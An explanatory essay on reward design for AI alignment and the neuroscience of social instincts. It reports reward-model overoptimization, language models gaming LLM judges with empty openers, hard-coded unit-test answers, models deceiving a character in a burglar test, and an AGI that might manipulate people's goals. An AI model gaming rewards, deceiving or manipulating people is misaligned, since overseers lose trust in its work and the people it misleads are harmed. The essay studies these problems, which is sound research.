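Byrnes anticipated the move in a footnote to his reply to Silver and Sutton. A reward function can contain a second learning algorithm, he writes, but this may only change the form that specification gaming takes. The agent gets its reward for whatever the judge approves of, and the judge can be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for true human preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized language models against the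 imitations. The imitation's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and α and β depend on the reward model. The first part of the journey brings real improvement. Beyond a certain distance, further optimization mostly exploits the judge's mistakes.

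Some of those mistakes are silly. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an empty opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They discovered this after a model in training collapsed into producing such openers, which the judge rewarded. They then trained a judge on examples of the trick, which made it much more resistant. Supporters of written principles can fairly say that this is how the method should progress, and Gao and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models trained on more data held up better. People still disagree about whether judges can keep up with agents cleverer than themselves or would merely teach those agents to conceal what they do.

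Developers of language models also usually penalize a model for moving too far from where it stood before reinforcement learning. Byrnes points out that without this penalty, a model may end up printing one word over and over because the judge happens to rate it highly. The penalty makes sense because the model already writes roughly as people do, so staying near its starting point keeps it near human behaviour. This safeguard would not carry over to a brain-like AGI, which would begin with random outputs. Its programmers would have no decent earlier version to hold it to, so the judge would have to be right about everything the agent might think of doing.

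## Simple drives from which concern for others is expected to emerge

Silver and Sutton, LeCun and the developers of language models all put something about people into the reward, such as a heart rate or a written rule. Other researchers doubt that this is necessary. Babies seem to start with fairly crude rewards, such as sugar and pain, and most of them grow into adults who care about somebody. A machine with simple drives and the right experience might do the same, and its designer could write a much shorter reward function.

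### Reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Such an agent would skip eating pizza if it could get the reward for eating it anyway. Turner argues, based on how reinforcement learning works, that a sufficiently clever reinforcement learner need not become one, though many people expect that any would.

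He has in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do without a world model. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the network's weights θ change after an action by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely, α is the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. The reward only scales the adjustment. The network that picks the next action need never receive it as an input.

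Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot drops litter in a bin. The robot's network is processing litter and bins at that moment, so the press strengthens the computations that led from seeing litter to grabbing it. Turner describes this as reward chiseling cognition into the agent. The robot might come to want tidy floors, or just to pick up anything shaped like litter, without representing the button.

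In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which excludes a brain-like AGI that would plan with a world model. Some of his readers think that capable planners, including people, do optimize for reward. The man who refuses an addictive drug is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim. But the more widely a planning agent explores, the more often experience corrects its critic, and the less its desires can differ from its reward.

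Turner has also answered people who see reward hacking in language models as a refutation of his view. He replies that a model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests has found an unintended solution to its task, which is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake.

If Turner is right, a reward function with no term for kindness could still produce a kind agent. But it could just as well produce an indifferent one, so he needs another reason to expect kindness.

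### What the genome cannot reach

Turner's companion essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), offers human beings as that reason. Our genome can't contain an instruction such as "when the neurons for death are active, be afraid", just as the mouse's genome can't pick out the cortical neurons for dark blobs. Turner infers that evolution could not have hardcoded the fear of death, or concern about whether one's family has enough to eat. These must develop from things the genome can specify, such as simple reward circuits and a learning algorithm, together with the experiences people usually have.

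With Quintin Pope, Turner developed this into shard theory, which treats a person's values as learned influences on decisions, each strengthened by past rewards in particular situations. When a baby tastes juice, the sugar triggers a reward that reinforces whatever brought the juice closer, and later the child makes plans to get juice. On this account, affection for a friend develops in the same way over a longer history, and anyone hoping to build a kind machine should study which rewards and experiences produce it.

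This is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the genome gets around it by having innate detectors train learned predictors, which can then respond to concepts the genome could not have specified in advance.

Turner argues persuasively that the genome doesn't connect directly to learned concepts, but the argument doesn't establish what the crude rewards are. If they include a circuit that responds to faces or voices, then evolution did put something social into the reward function, and a designer who included only rewards for sugar and penalties for pain would omit it.

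Simple drives, such as liking sugar and disliking pain, might be enough to produce concern for others in a child raised in the right family. A reader of Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) argued that young social animals can rarely look after themselves, so the well-being of others predicts their own. For example, a child who makes someone smile is more likely to get fed. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him as a boy, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. He added that adolescents are notorious for ignoring their parents' welfare while they still depend on it.

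The reader replied that being nice keeps benefiting people in almost every environment, and that many psychopaths learned their behaviour in abusive homes where being nice didn't help them. This may explain much of human politeness. But this kindness depends on expecting something in return, so an AGI that no longer needed anyone would have less reason to be kind.

### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, would build a great deal from one drive. Empowerment is the capacity of an agent's actions to affect its future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure that could guide an animal or a robot moment by moment, without needing a long history or knowledge of the whole world. In its later form, which uses the state of the world in place of the agent's sensations, the measure is

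E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of actions the agent could take from situation s, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would tell an observer about the resulting state. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions, so the measure concerns what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

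When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of a grid that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach 3 squares, for about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is 0.

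Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, lists simulated agents with only drives of this kind that moved to the centres of rooms, used keys and escaped from predators. He thinks the same drive explains much of human motivation. Money and social status are useful for almost any long-term aim. So is knowledge, which is why he treats curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment. He makes an exception for sexual attraction and the mechanisms of love and empathy that go with it, so his account doesn't make human kindness a by-product of seeking power. He also says that a purely self-empowering AGI is what people fear.

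### Pointing the drive at other people

Cannell proposes putting someone else's actions into the empowerment formula. Suppose a woman is in a locked room of 4 squares, and the calculation covers enough steps for her to reach any open square. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant unlocks the door to a garden of 12 more squares, her empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The assistant's reward goes up by 2 bits, although the assistant has no information about why she might want to go outside.

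If an assistant worked to give a person more options, programmers would not have to describe human values, because more options would probably make it easier for her to get whatever she wants in the long run. Cannell compares the proposal to the golden rule, since the assistant does for her what she would do for herself if she were far-sighted and selfish.

Cannell later found that Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) had already tested a similar idea. As he describes their experiments, an assistant in a grid world opened a door for a "leader" whose goals it didn't know, and moved out of the way so that the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant stood in the leader's path, because being in a tunnel reduces an agent's options. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than ones trained directly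 with supervision.

The difficulty in the blocked tunnel example is general, because people give up options to get things they want. Commenters objected that an AGI devoted to someone's empowerment would want them to accumulate resources and never use them. Cannell accepts that the formula favours saving, and suggests discounting the future at the rate people do, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. With either change, designers would again have to do some of the work of specifying what people value.

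Cannell acknowledges that the formula also leaves out other things people value. An AGI that empowered people might want them to upload their minds to computers and have fewer children. Cannell argues that the values furthest from empowerment are most likely to change anyway as people become posthuman. A commenter replied that whether the future is worth having depends on those values. People want fun for its own sake, and do things for fun long before they could know that it makes them more powerful.

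The same commenter doubted that an AGI would learn a reliable concept of empowerment. He had such a concept himself, but couldn't use it to work out how someone should spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle. He also wanted to see the exact training signal that would make an agent care about other people's empowerment. If an agent finds the thought of a helpless person unpleasant, it can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by ceasing to think about that person or to count them among those who matter.

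Cannell answers many technical objections by saying that they apply equally to a selfish AGI, which must also find itself in a learned model of the world. This is partly right, since an agent can't simply identify its influence with a particular output wire, which somebody might unplug. But a programmer knows which signals are the agent's motor commands and can use them to help it find itself, whereas nobody can list similar signals for every other person in the world.

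Cannell admits that testing the agent would also be hard. An altruistic AGI and a selfish one would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so their early behaviour might look the same. To tell them apart, he would rely on simulated worlds and tools for inspecting the agent's thoughts.

### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) returns to the proposal. He mainly objects that an AGI could change people's goals. It could help a woman by giving her more power, but it could also brainwash her into loving power, and she would then acquire more of it for the rest of her life. The formula contains no term for what she wants, so in the garden example her empowerment is 4 bits whether she wants to sit among the flowers or the AGI has talked her into guarding its servers.

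Byrnes doubts that anyone can define manipulation, which a rule against it would require. He thinks that people treat free will as an uncaused source of action. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the act to Bob's will and say that Ahmed was manipulated. An AGI that understood people well would see that every human desire has earlier causes, including upbringing, hunger and what the AGI itself just said, so it would find no uncaused will to protect. People also tend to call the same influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't, and an AGI could learn to do the same.

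He applies this to corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or shut down an AI. Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the single overriding goal of AI models, by training them to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. In 2024, Max Harms had acknowledged that he couldn't formally separate good influence on someone's values from bad. His stopgap was to penalize the AI for any difference, good or bad, between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He conceded that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want, but after Harms replied, he allowed that this might overstate the problem.

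Another option is an AI that gives information and has no preference about what people conclude. Byrnes likes this better but thinks it would make the AI useless for its most important job. He wants AGI to work out surprising truths about AI safety and explain them, and he doubts it could do so without caring whether its listeners understand.

One commenter thought a precise notion of non-manipulation must exist, because any general intelligence breaks problems into subproblems and must keep the parts working on them from rewriting each other's goals. Byrnes replied with the example of someone who is drying a wet sweater and wants to look good tonight. They won't use a heat that would shrink it, because looking good stays in the back of their mind and still determines which plans appeal to them. He doesn't think this requires separate parts that are kept from changing each other's goals.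 Others pointed out that many cases of manipulation are clear, and that an AI could refer the doubtful ones to people. That seems a reasonable way to run a present-day assistant, but it is less reassuring if the AI can influence the people who make the judgement.

Cannell replied too, writing that empowerment was never meant to be the absence of manipulation, and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He argued that every alignment proposal faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. He may be right, but then anyone who wants an AGI to leave their goals alone must add something to the empowerment drive.

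### Empathy by default

A different hope is that concern for others arises in an ordinary brain without being specifically built in. Beren Millidge argues for this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which Byrnes quotes at length and disputes. The brain's innate rewards are few and simple, while the cortex can represent an enormous number of situations, so the critic (Millidge calls it a learnt reward model) must generalize from situations it has experienced to ones it hasn't. A good world model will represent "I am in pain" and "my friend is in pain" in similar ways, because pain is much the same whoever has it. The critic may then assign the friend's pain some of the negative value it learned from the agent's own, so even an agent with a purely selfish reward function could dislike seeing others suffer. Millidge thinks evolution then adjusted this reaction,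 often by weakening it towards rivals and outsiders.

Byrnes accepts that the critic could make this mistake but expects it to correct itself. His argument is qualitative, but it is easy to put numbers on it using the learning rule for the maze. Suppose the agent's own pain has a strength of 1, and the first sight of a friend's pain sets off a reaction of 0.5. No pain of the agent's own follows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reaction becomes

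0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45

After 10 such occasions the reaction is 0.17, and after 20 it is 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06. If the friend's pain instead led to the agent's own pain one time in five, the reaction would settle near 0.2. This might happen with a child whose parents are less able to look after the child when they are hurt. The child's reaction would start falling again after leaving home.

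This treats the friend's pain as a separate entry in a table. In a brain, thoughts of one's own pain and of a friend's pain share neurons, so each new pain of the agent's own would slightly strengthen its reaction to the friend's pain and slow the decline. The reaction would still approach zero as long as some neurons distinguished the two cases. Byrnes thinks they plainly do, since no sane adult confuses their own lunch with someone else's. He compares this to tofu and feta, which look alike and are both eaten with a fork. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, but will find out at the first bite.

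The speed of the decline depends on the learning rate, and a slow rate could help his opponents' case. Byrnes gives the example of tensing your stomach when something flashes in the corner of your eye. Even if only 2% of such flashes come before a punch, tensing is worthwhile, so he expects the brain to learn very slowly from false alarms. If the learning rate for unnecessary sympathy were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same fall from 0.5 to 0.06 would take about 2,100 occasions. Byrnes doubts that this would preserve empathy. He guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to deciding whether to cringe, which would let it draw much finer distinctions between thoughts. Measuring how fast spillover sympathy fades in a child would do more to settle the question, but nobody in the exchange offered such a measurement.

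Another version of the idea starts from the difficulty of predicting other people. Each of us has a brain that is very good at behaving like a person, so it makes sense to use it to simulate others. If the simulation uses the circuits that produce our own feelings, we might end up feeling what they feel. Byrnes agrees that we simulate people this way, but distinguishes simulating them from wanting to help them. A torturer, for example, may be excellent at imagining what his victim feels. One reader described coming from behind in a strategy game and chuckling at his opponent's dismay, which he could imagine well but did not share.

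A machine can predict what another agent will do without caring about that agent. AlphaZero uses the same network to predict its opponent's moves and to choose its own, but it scores whatever is good for the opponent as bad for itself.

Millidge and Byrnes may disagree less than this suggests. When Byrnes pressed him, Millidge seemed open to an additional mechanism that stops the critic from unlearning the spillover. Byrnes doesn't object to such a mechanism, but wants to know exactly what it is. A designer would then have to write it into the reward function or the learning algorithm. Byrnes also thinks that the lasting overlap between thoughts of one's own happiness and a friend's is probably an ingredient in the real social instincts.

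### Training a model to represent others as itself

The company AE Studio has tried to impose the overlap directly. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes its inspiration from neuroscience. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others between responses to their own pain and to other people's in the anterior insula, a brain region, and people with psychopathic traits show less. These correlations fit Byrnes's view about as well as Millidge's, since a social instinct might use the overlap or produce it.

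The researchers fine-tuned three open language models of 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they concerned. One says that you intend to steal an item and asks which room you would recommend to yourself, and the other says the same of a burglar named Bob. They ran both through the model, recorded the activity at one layer, and adjusted the weights to reduce

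L = (1/d) Σ (A_self,i − A_other,i)²

where A_self,i and A_other,i are the activities of unit i on the two sentences and d is the number of units. The training never tells the model that honesty is good. The idea is that lying requires a speaker to treat what it tells others differently from what it tells itself, so a model that represents Bob as it represents itself should find lying harder.

In the test, the model shares a house with Bob. The prompt specifies which room holds an expensive object and gives the model the goal of stealing the object and keeping others from getting it. When Bob asks where the object is, recommending a room with a cheap object counts as deception. The "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" scenarios tested whether the effect would carry over to other stories.

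| Deceptive answers | Mistral, 7B | Gemma, 27B | CalmeRys, 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar test, before | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, after overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure Hunt, before → after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape Room, before → after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |

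The results after training are averages over five runs, each with 250 questions in the burglar test. A workshop version of the paper gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. Training hardly reduced the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning scored out of 10, Mistral stayed at about 7.3 and the larger models lost less than half a point each.

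Carauleanu and colleagues also report that overlap training significantly reduced deception in a simple simulated world. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a second agent, which can't tell them apart, follows the first. A deceptive leader heads for the fake landmark first, which traps its follower.

The drop in deception is large, and the larger models carried it over to stories they hadn't trained on. It is less clear that greater overlap between self and other caused the drop. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other across the MLP layers, where much of the network's processing happens, was the same before and after training. The researchers found a decrease only in the attention layers, the type of layer they had trained on. The training sentences also closely resemble the burglar test, with the same theft and the same kind of recommendation, so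 a model could do well by learning to give Bob the answer it would give itself. Mistral's failure on Treasure Hunt suggests that it learned something roughly that narrow.

Honesty towards Bob is also different from concern for him. The model gives Bob, a burglar, the correct location of the valuables, but the researchers didn't test whether it would be concerned if he got hurt.

Byrnes counts Marc Carauleanu among the people who expect empathy by default, and disputes the theory behind the work. The experiments don't resolve his objection, because the researchers stopped training the language models before testing them, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning. If telling Bob the truth repeatedly reduced its reward, training would push its critic to distinguish Bob from the AGI again, unless the programmers kept applying the overlap penalty for as long as the AGI learned. The researchers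 also checked that the models could still identify where Bob believed an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, and they answered correctly at least 95% of the time on average. An agent needs that ability to deal with people, but the critic would also use it to unlearn the overlap.

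## How an innate reward could recognise another person's feelings

Byrnes expects the brain to unlearn any concern for others that comes only from confusing them with oneself. His account of compassion still relies on the overlap between the thoughts "I am happy" and "my friend is happy", but it adds fixed machinery that detects the overlap at certain moments and prevents learning from erasing it. If people work this way, a programmer might be able to write something similar into an AGI's reward function.

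### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them as well as to its readers. A program can manipulate the words "horse" and "stripes" according to rules, and readers will take its output to be about animals, but nothing in the program connects either word with an animal. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more words the learner doesn't know.

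Harnad built on John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a perfect rule book. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle was asking whether such a system understands anything, while Harnad asked only how its symbols could have meaning and thought this problem had a solution. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal, which starts from the senses. A system first learns to distinguish and identify sensory inputs, which gives it a basic set of grounded symbols, and then combines these to form the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

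Harnad's solution does not solve Byrnes's problem. In Byrnes's model, the cortex learns its concepts from the senses, so they already have the kind of connection to the world that Harnad wanted. But the hypothalamus and brainstem need to respond to those concepts, and they have no way to tell what each one means. To these fixed circuits, everything a person knows is a huge collection of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

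Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have extended his problem to other kinds of representation. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) argues that several problems share the name, and that not all of them deserve attention from philosophers or engineers. One of the problems it lists is finding the settings that link words to types of object. Byrnes's version is closest to that one, because he needs a fixed circuit to react to the right patterns but not to understand them.

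His example is a person who hears from Jun that Xiu finds him cute. The news should immediately trigger an innate reaction, and a quite different one than if he heard that Fang finds him cute. The genome could perhaps use the fact that sounds are processed in one part of the cortex and sights in another, but this doesn't help distinguish the two pieces of news, because both involve the same parts and nearly the same concepts.

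*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* rejects two easy answers, using an example in which an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The genome can't connect the listener's concepts of Rita and politics to a circuit for hurt feelings, just as it can't wire a mouse's fear of dark blobs to the visual cortex. Leaving a learning algorithm to find the connection isn't enough either, because the algorithm would need a signal to show when it was right, so some innate circuit would already have to detect insults.

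Byrnes thinks that a solution exists, but he admits that there might not be one. In that case, the cortex doesn't learn from scratch after all. Evolutionary psychologists who believe in inborn modules would welcome that conclusion.

### A simpler case: goslings and their mothers

In filial imprinting, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, almost always its mother, between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it. Byrnes uses this as a simpler example before the harder case of recognising another person's feelings.

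In his sketch, a crude detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. The detector can't be very selective, because goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes. A separate learner receives more detailed visual information. Whenever the detector fires, the learner adjusts itself to give a high output for whatever the gosling is looking at. After the sixteenth hour, its learning rate drops to zero and its settings stay fixed for life.

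The crude detector fires while the mother is in view, which in effect labels her appearance for the learner. The genome can't specify what a particular mother goose looks like, but it can specify where the learner's output goes, so other fixed circuits can use that output to reward the gosling for staying close to her. Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature closely enough to know whether this account is correct, but it shows how a fixed circuit can respond to something the animal had to learn.

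A gosling only has to recognise an object, but Jun's listener has to react to somebody's opinion, which no detector can sense. In November 2024 Byrnes proposed how people might do this, and has since revised the proposal, most recently in the May 2026 preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The proposal uses the same kinds of parts and adds a way of treating one's own concepts of feelings as information about someone else.

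### Crude detectors and learned predictors

The brainstem contains detectors for some things that mattered to our ancestors. A spider detector, for instance, responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as scuttling, so it also fires at centipedes and can miss a venomous spider that sits still.

Byrnes proposes similar detectors for people, which respond to faces, voices, a human gait or a touch. He infers them from the innate ways nearly all animals treat conspecifics (members of their own species), such as mating, fighting or huddling. He thinks all these detectors trigger one fast response, which he now calls the social attention reflex and used to call the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Animal behaviour is good evidence for the detectors but weaker evidence for a shared reflex, since mating and fighting could each have its own detector.

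A detector can't explain why people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. For this Byrnes uses a short-term predictor, a supervised learner with three connections. Its context is whatever the cortex is representing at the moment, its output is a prediction of an innate reaction, and its supervisor is the reaction that actually occurs. In the simplest version, if the context consists of features x₁, x₂ and so on, the output is

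w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and after each experience every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = α × (supervisor − output) × xᵢ

where α is the learning rate. A few frights give a high weight to the sight of spiders, and others to cobwebs and to the word "spider". The output can then trigger the same jittery feeling as the detector, with no spider in view. Byrnes describes this as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

A reader asked why such learning doesn't make someone afraid of exercise bikes after a spider drops onto one in the basement. Byrnes replied that it does, very slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reaction of 1, a single fright gives a weight of 0.1 to each feature present, such as exercise bikes in general, this bike, this basement and the dim light. Together, these four produce a reaction of 0.4 the next time the person goes down there. A different bike at the gym produces only 0.1, which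 may be too weak to notice, and a few uneventful visits would erase it.

A fixed circuit can also combine a detector with several predictors. Byrnes suggests that this explains why some small children fear strangers. An adult's presence triggers fear unless the child's predictors forecast comfort or affection. If the stranger stays for a while, plays and does no harm, the circuit stops triggering fear. This trains the predictors to forecast that the child will be relaxed around that person, so the child isn't frightened at the next visit.

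Byrnes calls the detectors and predictors "rock-solid", but he is less sure how the brain uses them to find out what another person is feeling.

### Why generalization has to happen before the reward

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes argues that a predictor is necessary even though a value function already generalizes. Without a predictor, the reward function could punish the sight of a spider and rely on the value function to extend the punishment to similar situations, but Byrnes explains why he thinks this would fail.

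He compares seeing a big spider with having reason to believe that one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are dangerous, but the genome can build a detector only for the visible spider. Suppose the detector gives a reward of −1, and the value function assigns −0.5 to the thought of the hidden spider because the two situations are so similar. If the thought itself brings no punishment, the value function will correct the −0.5 as an error, just as it would unlearn sympathy for a friend's pain. With a learning rate of 0.1, 20 such thoughts would bring the value to about −0.06, and the person would soon learn to feel better about a visible spider by closing their eyes.

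Now suppose a short-term predictor comes before the reward. The thought of the hidden spider triggers some of the innate reaction, and the reward function turns this into a real reward of −0.4. The value then moves from −0.5 towards −0.4. It is about −0.41 after 20 thoughts and stays there however often the thought comes back. Byrnes calls this generalization upstream of the reward signals, and he calls what the value function does downstream generalization. *Reward Function Design* lists this distinction among five ideas he finds indispensable for designing rewards, and notes that most reinforcement learning research doesn't use it.

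The spider example is easy to understand but isn't the best evidence for the idea. A hidden spider often becomes a visible one, and temporal-difference learning would carry some of the punishment from seeing it back to the earlier thought, just as it carried reward back to the corridor outside the room with food. That alone could keep the thought of a hidden spider somewhat frightening. The example of a friend who falls ill abroad is much stronger evidence. Someone who gets the news may never see the friend suffer, so no later punishment would keep the thought unpleasant, yet people continue to feel bad about such things.

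A predictor also learns, so it might correct itself as the value function does. When someone thinks about a friend's pain, their own body isn't in pain, so an ordinary supervised learner would learn to stop responding to the thought. To prevent this, Byrnes's proposal controls when the predictor can learn.

### Attention and a learning rate that switches off

When the spider detector fires, it triggers a reflex that turns the eyes and head towards the spider and involuntarily draws attention to it. Byrnes thinks this also restricts what the cortex can represent. Someone can look at a swamp while imagining a singer's new dress because their visual concepts don't have to match what their eyes are sending. Once the reflex makes them attend to what they see, their visual concepts have to match it, so they stop imagining the dress.

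The same can happen with interoception, the sense of how one's own body feels. An itchy insect bite attracts attention much as a sudden noise does. While a person attends to the itch, the cortex's concepts of bodily feelings have to match what the body is feeling. When attention moves elsewhere, those concepts can respond to other things, such as the emotions of a character in a novel.

Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes these concepts of feelings as its context. It always produces an output but learns only while the person is attending to their own body. He calls it an "interoceptive concept finder" and compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool AI researchers use to look for a known property in a network's unlabelled activity. If the innate signal is physiological arousal (a racing heart and general alertness), the predictor finds the concepts in the cortex that accompany it.

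The hypothalamus and brainstem already have the arousal signal, but they can't interpret what the cortex has learned about being worked up, because the cortex's concepts have no labels. The predictor connects those concepts to a signal whose meaning the genome has fixed. Byrnes thinks this would also help with planning, because the predictor could signal to the fixed circuits that an imagined plan is likely to be stressful.

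The predictor has to stop learning while someone reads the novel. If the hero is in a rage, the reader's concept of rage is active, but their body may be only mildly angry or entirely calm. A predictor that learned from this would come to associate rage with a calm body and get worse at recognising rage. The useful learning happens while the person attends to their own feelings, because the concept and the body then match.

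Byrnes's evidence for brief gaps in attention includes change blindness, where people miss large changes to a scene they think they are watching closely. Such gaps may last a fraction of a second, so introspection is a poor test of whether they occur. He feels "pretty good" about this part of the theory, although he doesn't know how the brain adjusts the learning rate. Perhaps the chemical messenger acetylcholine does it, or the error signal falls to zero. He rewrote the passage in May 2026 because he decided that his original example of why learning must stop was somewhat incorrect and had little to do with social instincts.

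### Reading one's own feeling-concepts as another person's

Suppose Zoe walks in and someone's social attention reflex fires. They turn towards her and start thinking about her. According to Byrnes, the reflex also briefly pulls their attention away from their own bodily feelings. The concepts of feelings active in their mind then no longer have to match their own body, so the ones that become active are those that best fit the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks tense, the concept of stress becomes active.

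The predictor that learned to recognise stress from the person's own body now responds to Zoe's stress. A gate passes its output to the social circuits only while the reflex is active, so those circuits can treat whatever arrives as information about someone else. The genome has to specify only this rule, not what stress looks like in another person. Byrnes calls this event a transient empathetic simulation.

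Learning makes this possible. A child forms a concept of pleasure from their own feelings and notices that they tend to smile when they feel it. The predictor learns to associate this concept with the innate pleasure signal. Later, another person's smile activates the concept of smiling, which weakly activates the concept of pleasure and so makes the predictor fire.

Made-up numbers show what would go wrong without the control on learning. Let x be the activity of the concept of pleasure, and let z be 1 when the thought is about Zoe and 0 otherwise. The person's own experience has given x a weight of 1. When Zoe smiles, x rises to 0.5, and the predictor correctly indicates that she seems fairly pleased. The person's own body registers no pleasure, however, so a predictor that was still learning would count its output as a mistake. It would eventually give z a weight of −0.5, and the next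 time Zoe smiled its output would be

1 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0

When Zoe appears, the same reflex that draws attention away from the body also stops the predictor from learning, so z never gains a weight. If learning continued, the predictor would learn that Zoe's happiness isn't the person's own, which is the kind of unlearning that Byrnes predicted for the value function in *Against empathy-by-default*. Learning resumes the next time the person attends to their own pleasure, which keeps the predictor up to date if the cortex gradually changes how it represents pleasure.

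Byrnes criticised Millidge for expecting empathy to arise by default, and asked what would stop the brain from correcting the overlap between self and other. His own proposal answers that question. He and Millidge agree that the overlap exists, but in Byrnes's proposal it supplies information, and fixed circuits determine whether that information makes the person feel good or bad.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a third account, in which our ancestors' brains first evolved circuits to model other apes and then reused them to model themselves. Other people's emotions therefore go to the "same memory address" as one's own, and empathy is on by default for anyone we see as similar to ourselves. In Byrnes's theory, a person instead learns the concepts from their own feelings first and then applies them to others. That theory also includes a separate gate that lets the brain tell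 whose feeling it is reading.

Byrnes distinguishes transient empathetic simulation from what we normally call empathy because people often respond to a feeling with a different one. An angry person, for example, may become even angrier on seeing that the other person is calm. A transient empathetic simulation is a reading of someone else's feeling that lasts a fraction of a second. It need not involve imagining oneself in their place, and may be no more than a learned association between a stressed person's face and the concept of stress. What we normally call empathy is slower, often deliberate, and leaves us feeling much as the other person does. Byrnes thinks this happens when the reading is strong and lasts long enough for the brain's fixed circuits to adopt it as the observer's own state.

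The earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor in the employee's brain uses the sight of Zoe as context. It learns that conversations with her are stressful and raises the employee's arousal as she approaches. Another predictor uses concepts of feelings as context and detects whether Zoe herself seems stressed. The employee's brain can therefore register that Zoe is relaxed even while the employee is terrified.

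The method works only for feelings that the fixed circuits already have signals for. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, a person can work out what she sees, but the hypothalamus has no signal for saxophones, so it can't react to what she sees. Byrnes concludes that social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel. For the same reason, an AGI built on this plan would need its own signal for pleasure and displeasure, or something close to it. Without one, its predictor would have nothing to learn from, and even if the AGI understood human pain, its reward function couldn't detect it.

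One reader proposed that the brain could instead detect smiles and other facial cues directly. Byrnes doubts this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The reader also found that "she's happy" and "I'm happy" were alike as statements, but neither was much like being happy. Byrnes answered that people can learn which outward signs go with their own feelings, and later use those signs to infer what someone else feels. This is plausible, but the theory requires the inference to be reliable enough for a simple predictor to use, and nobody has measured whether it is. Byrnes considers this step the newest of the four and is somewhat less confident of it than of the others.

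### The compassion and spite circuit

Knowing that Zoe is unhappy doesn't determine whether someone feels sorry or glad about it, so Byrnes adds a signal for whether she is a friend or an enemy. If the signal is positive, Zoe's pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant. If it is negative, these reactions reverse, which produces spite and schadenfreude. At its most negative, the signal leads to physical attack.

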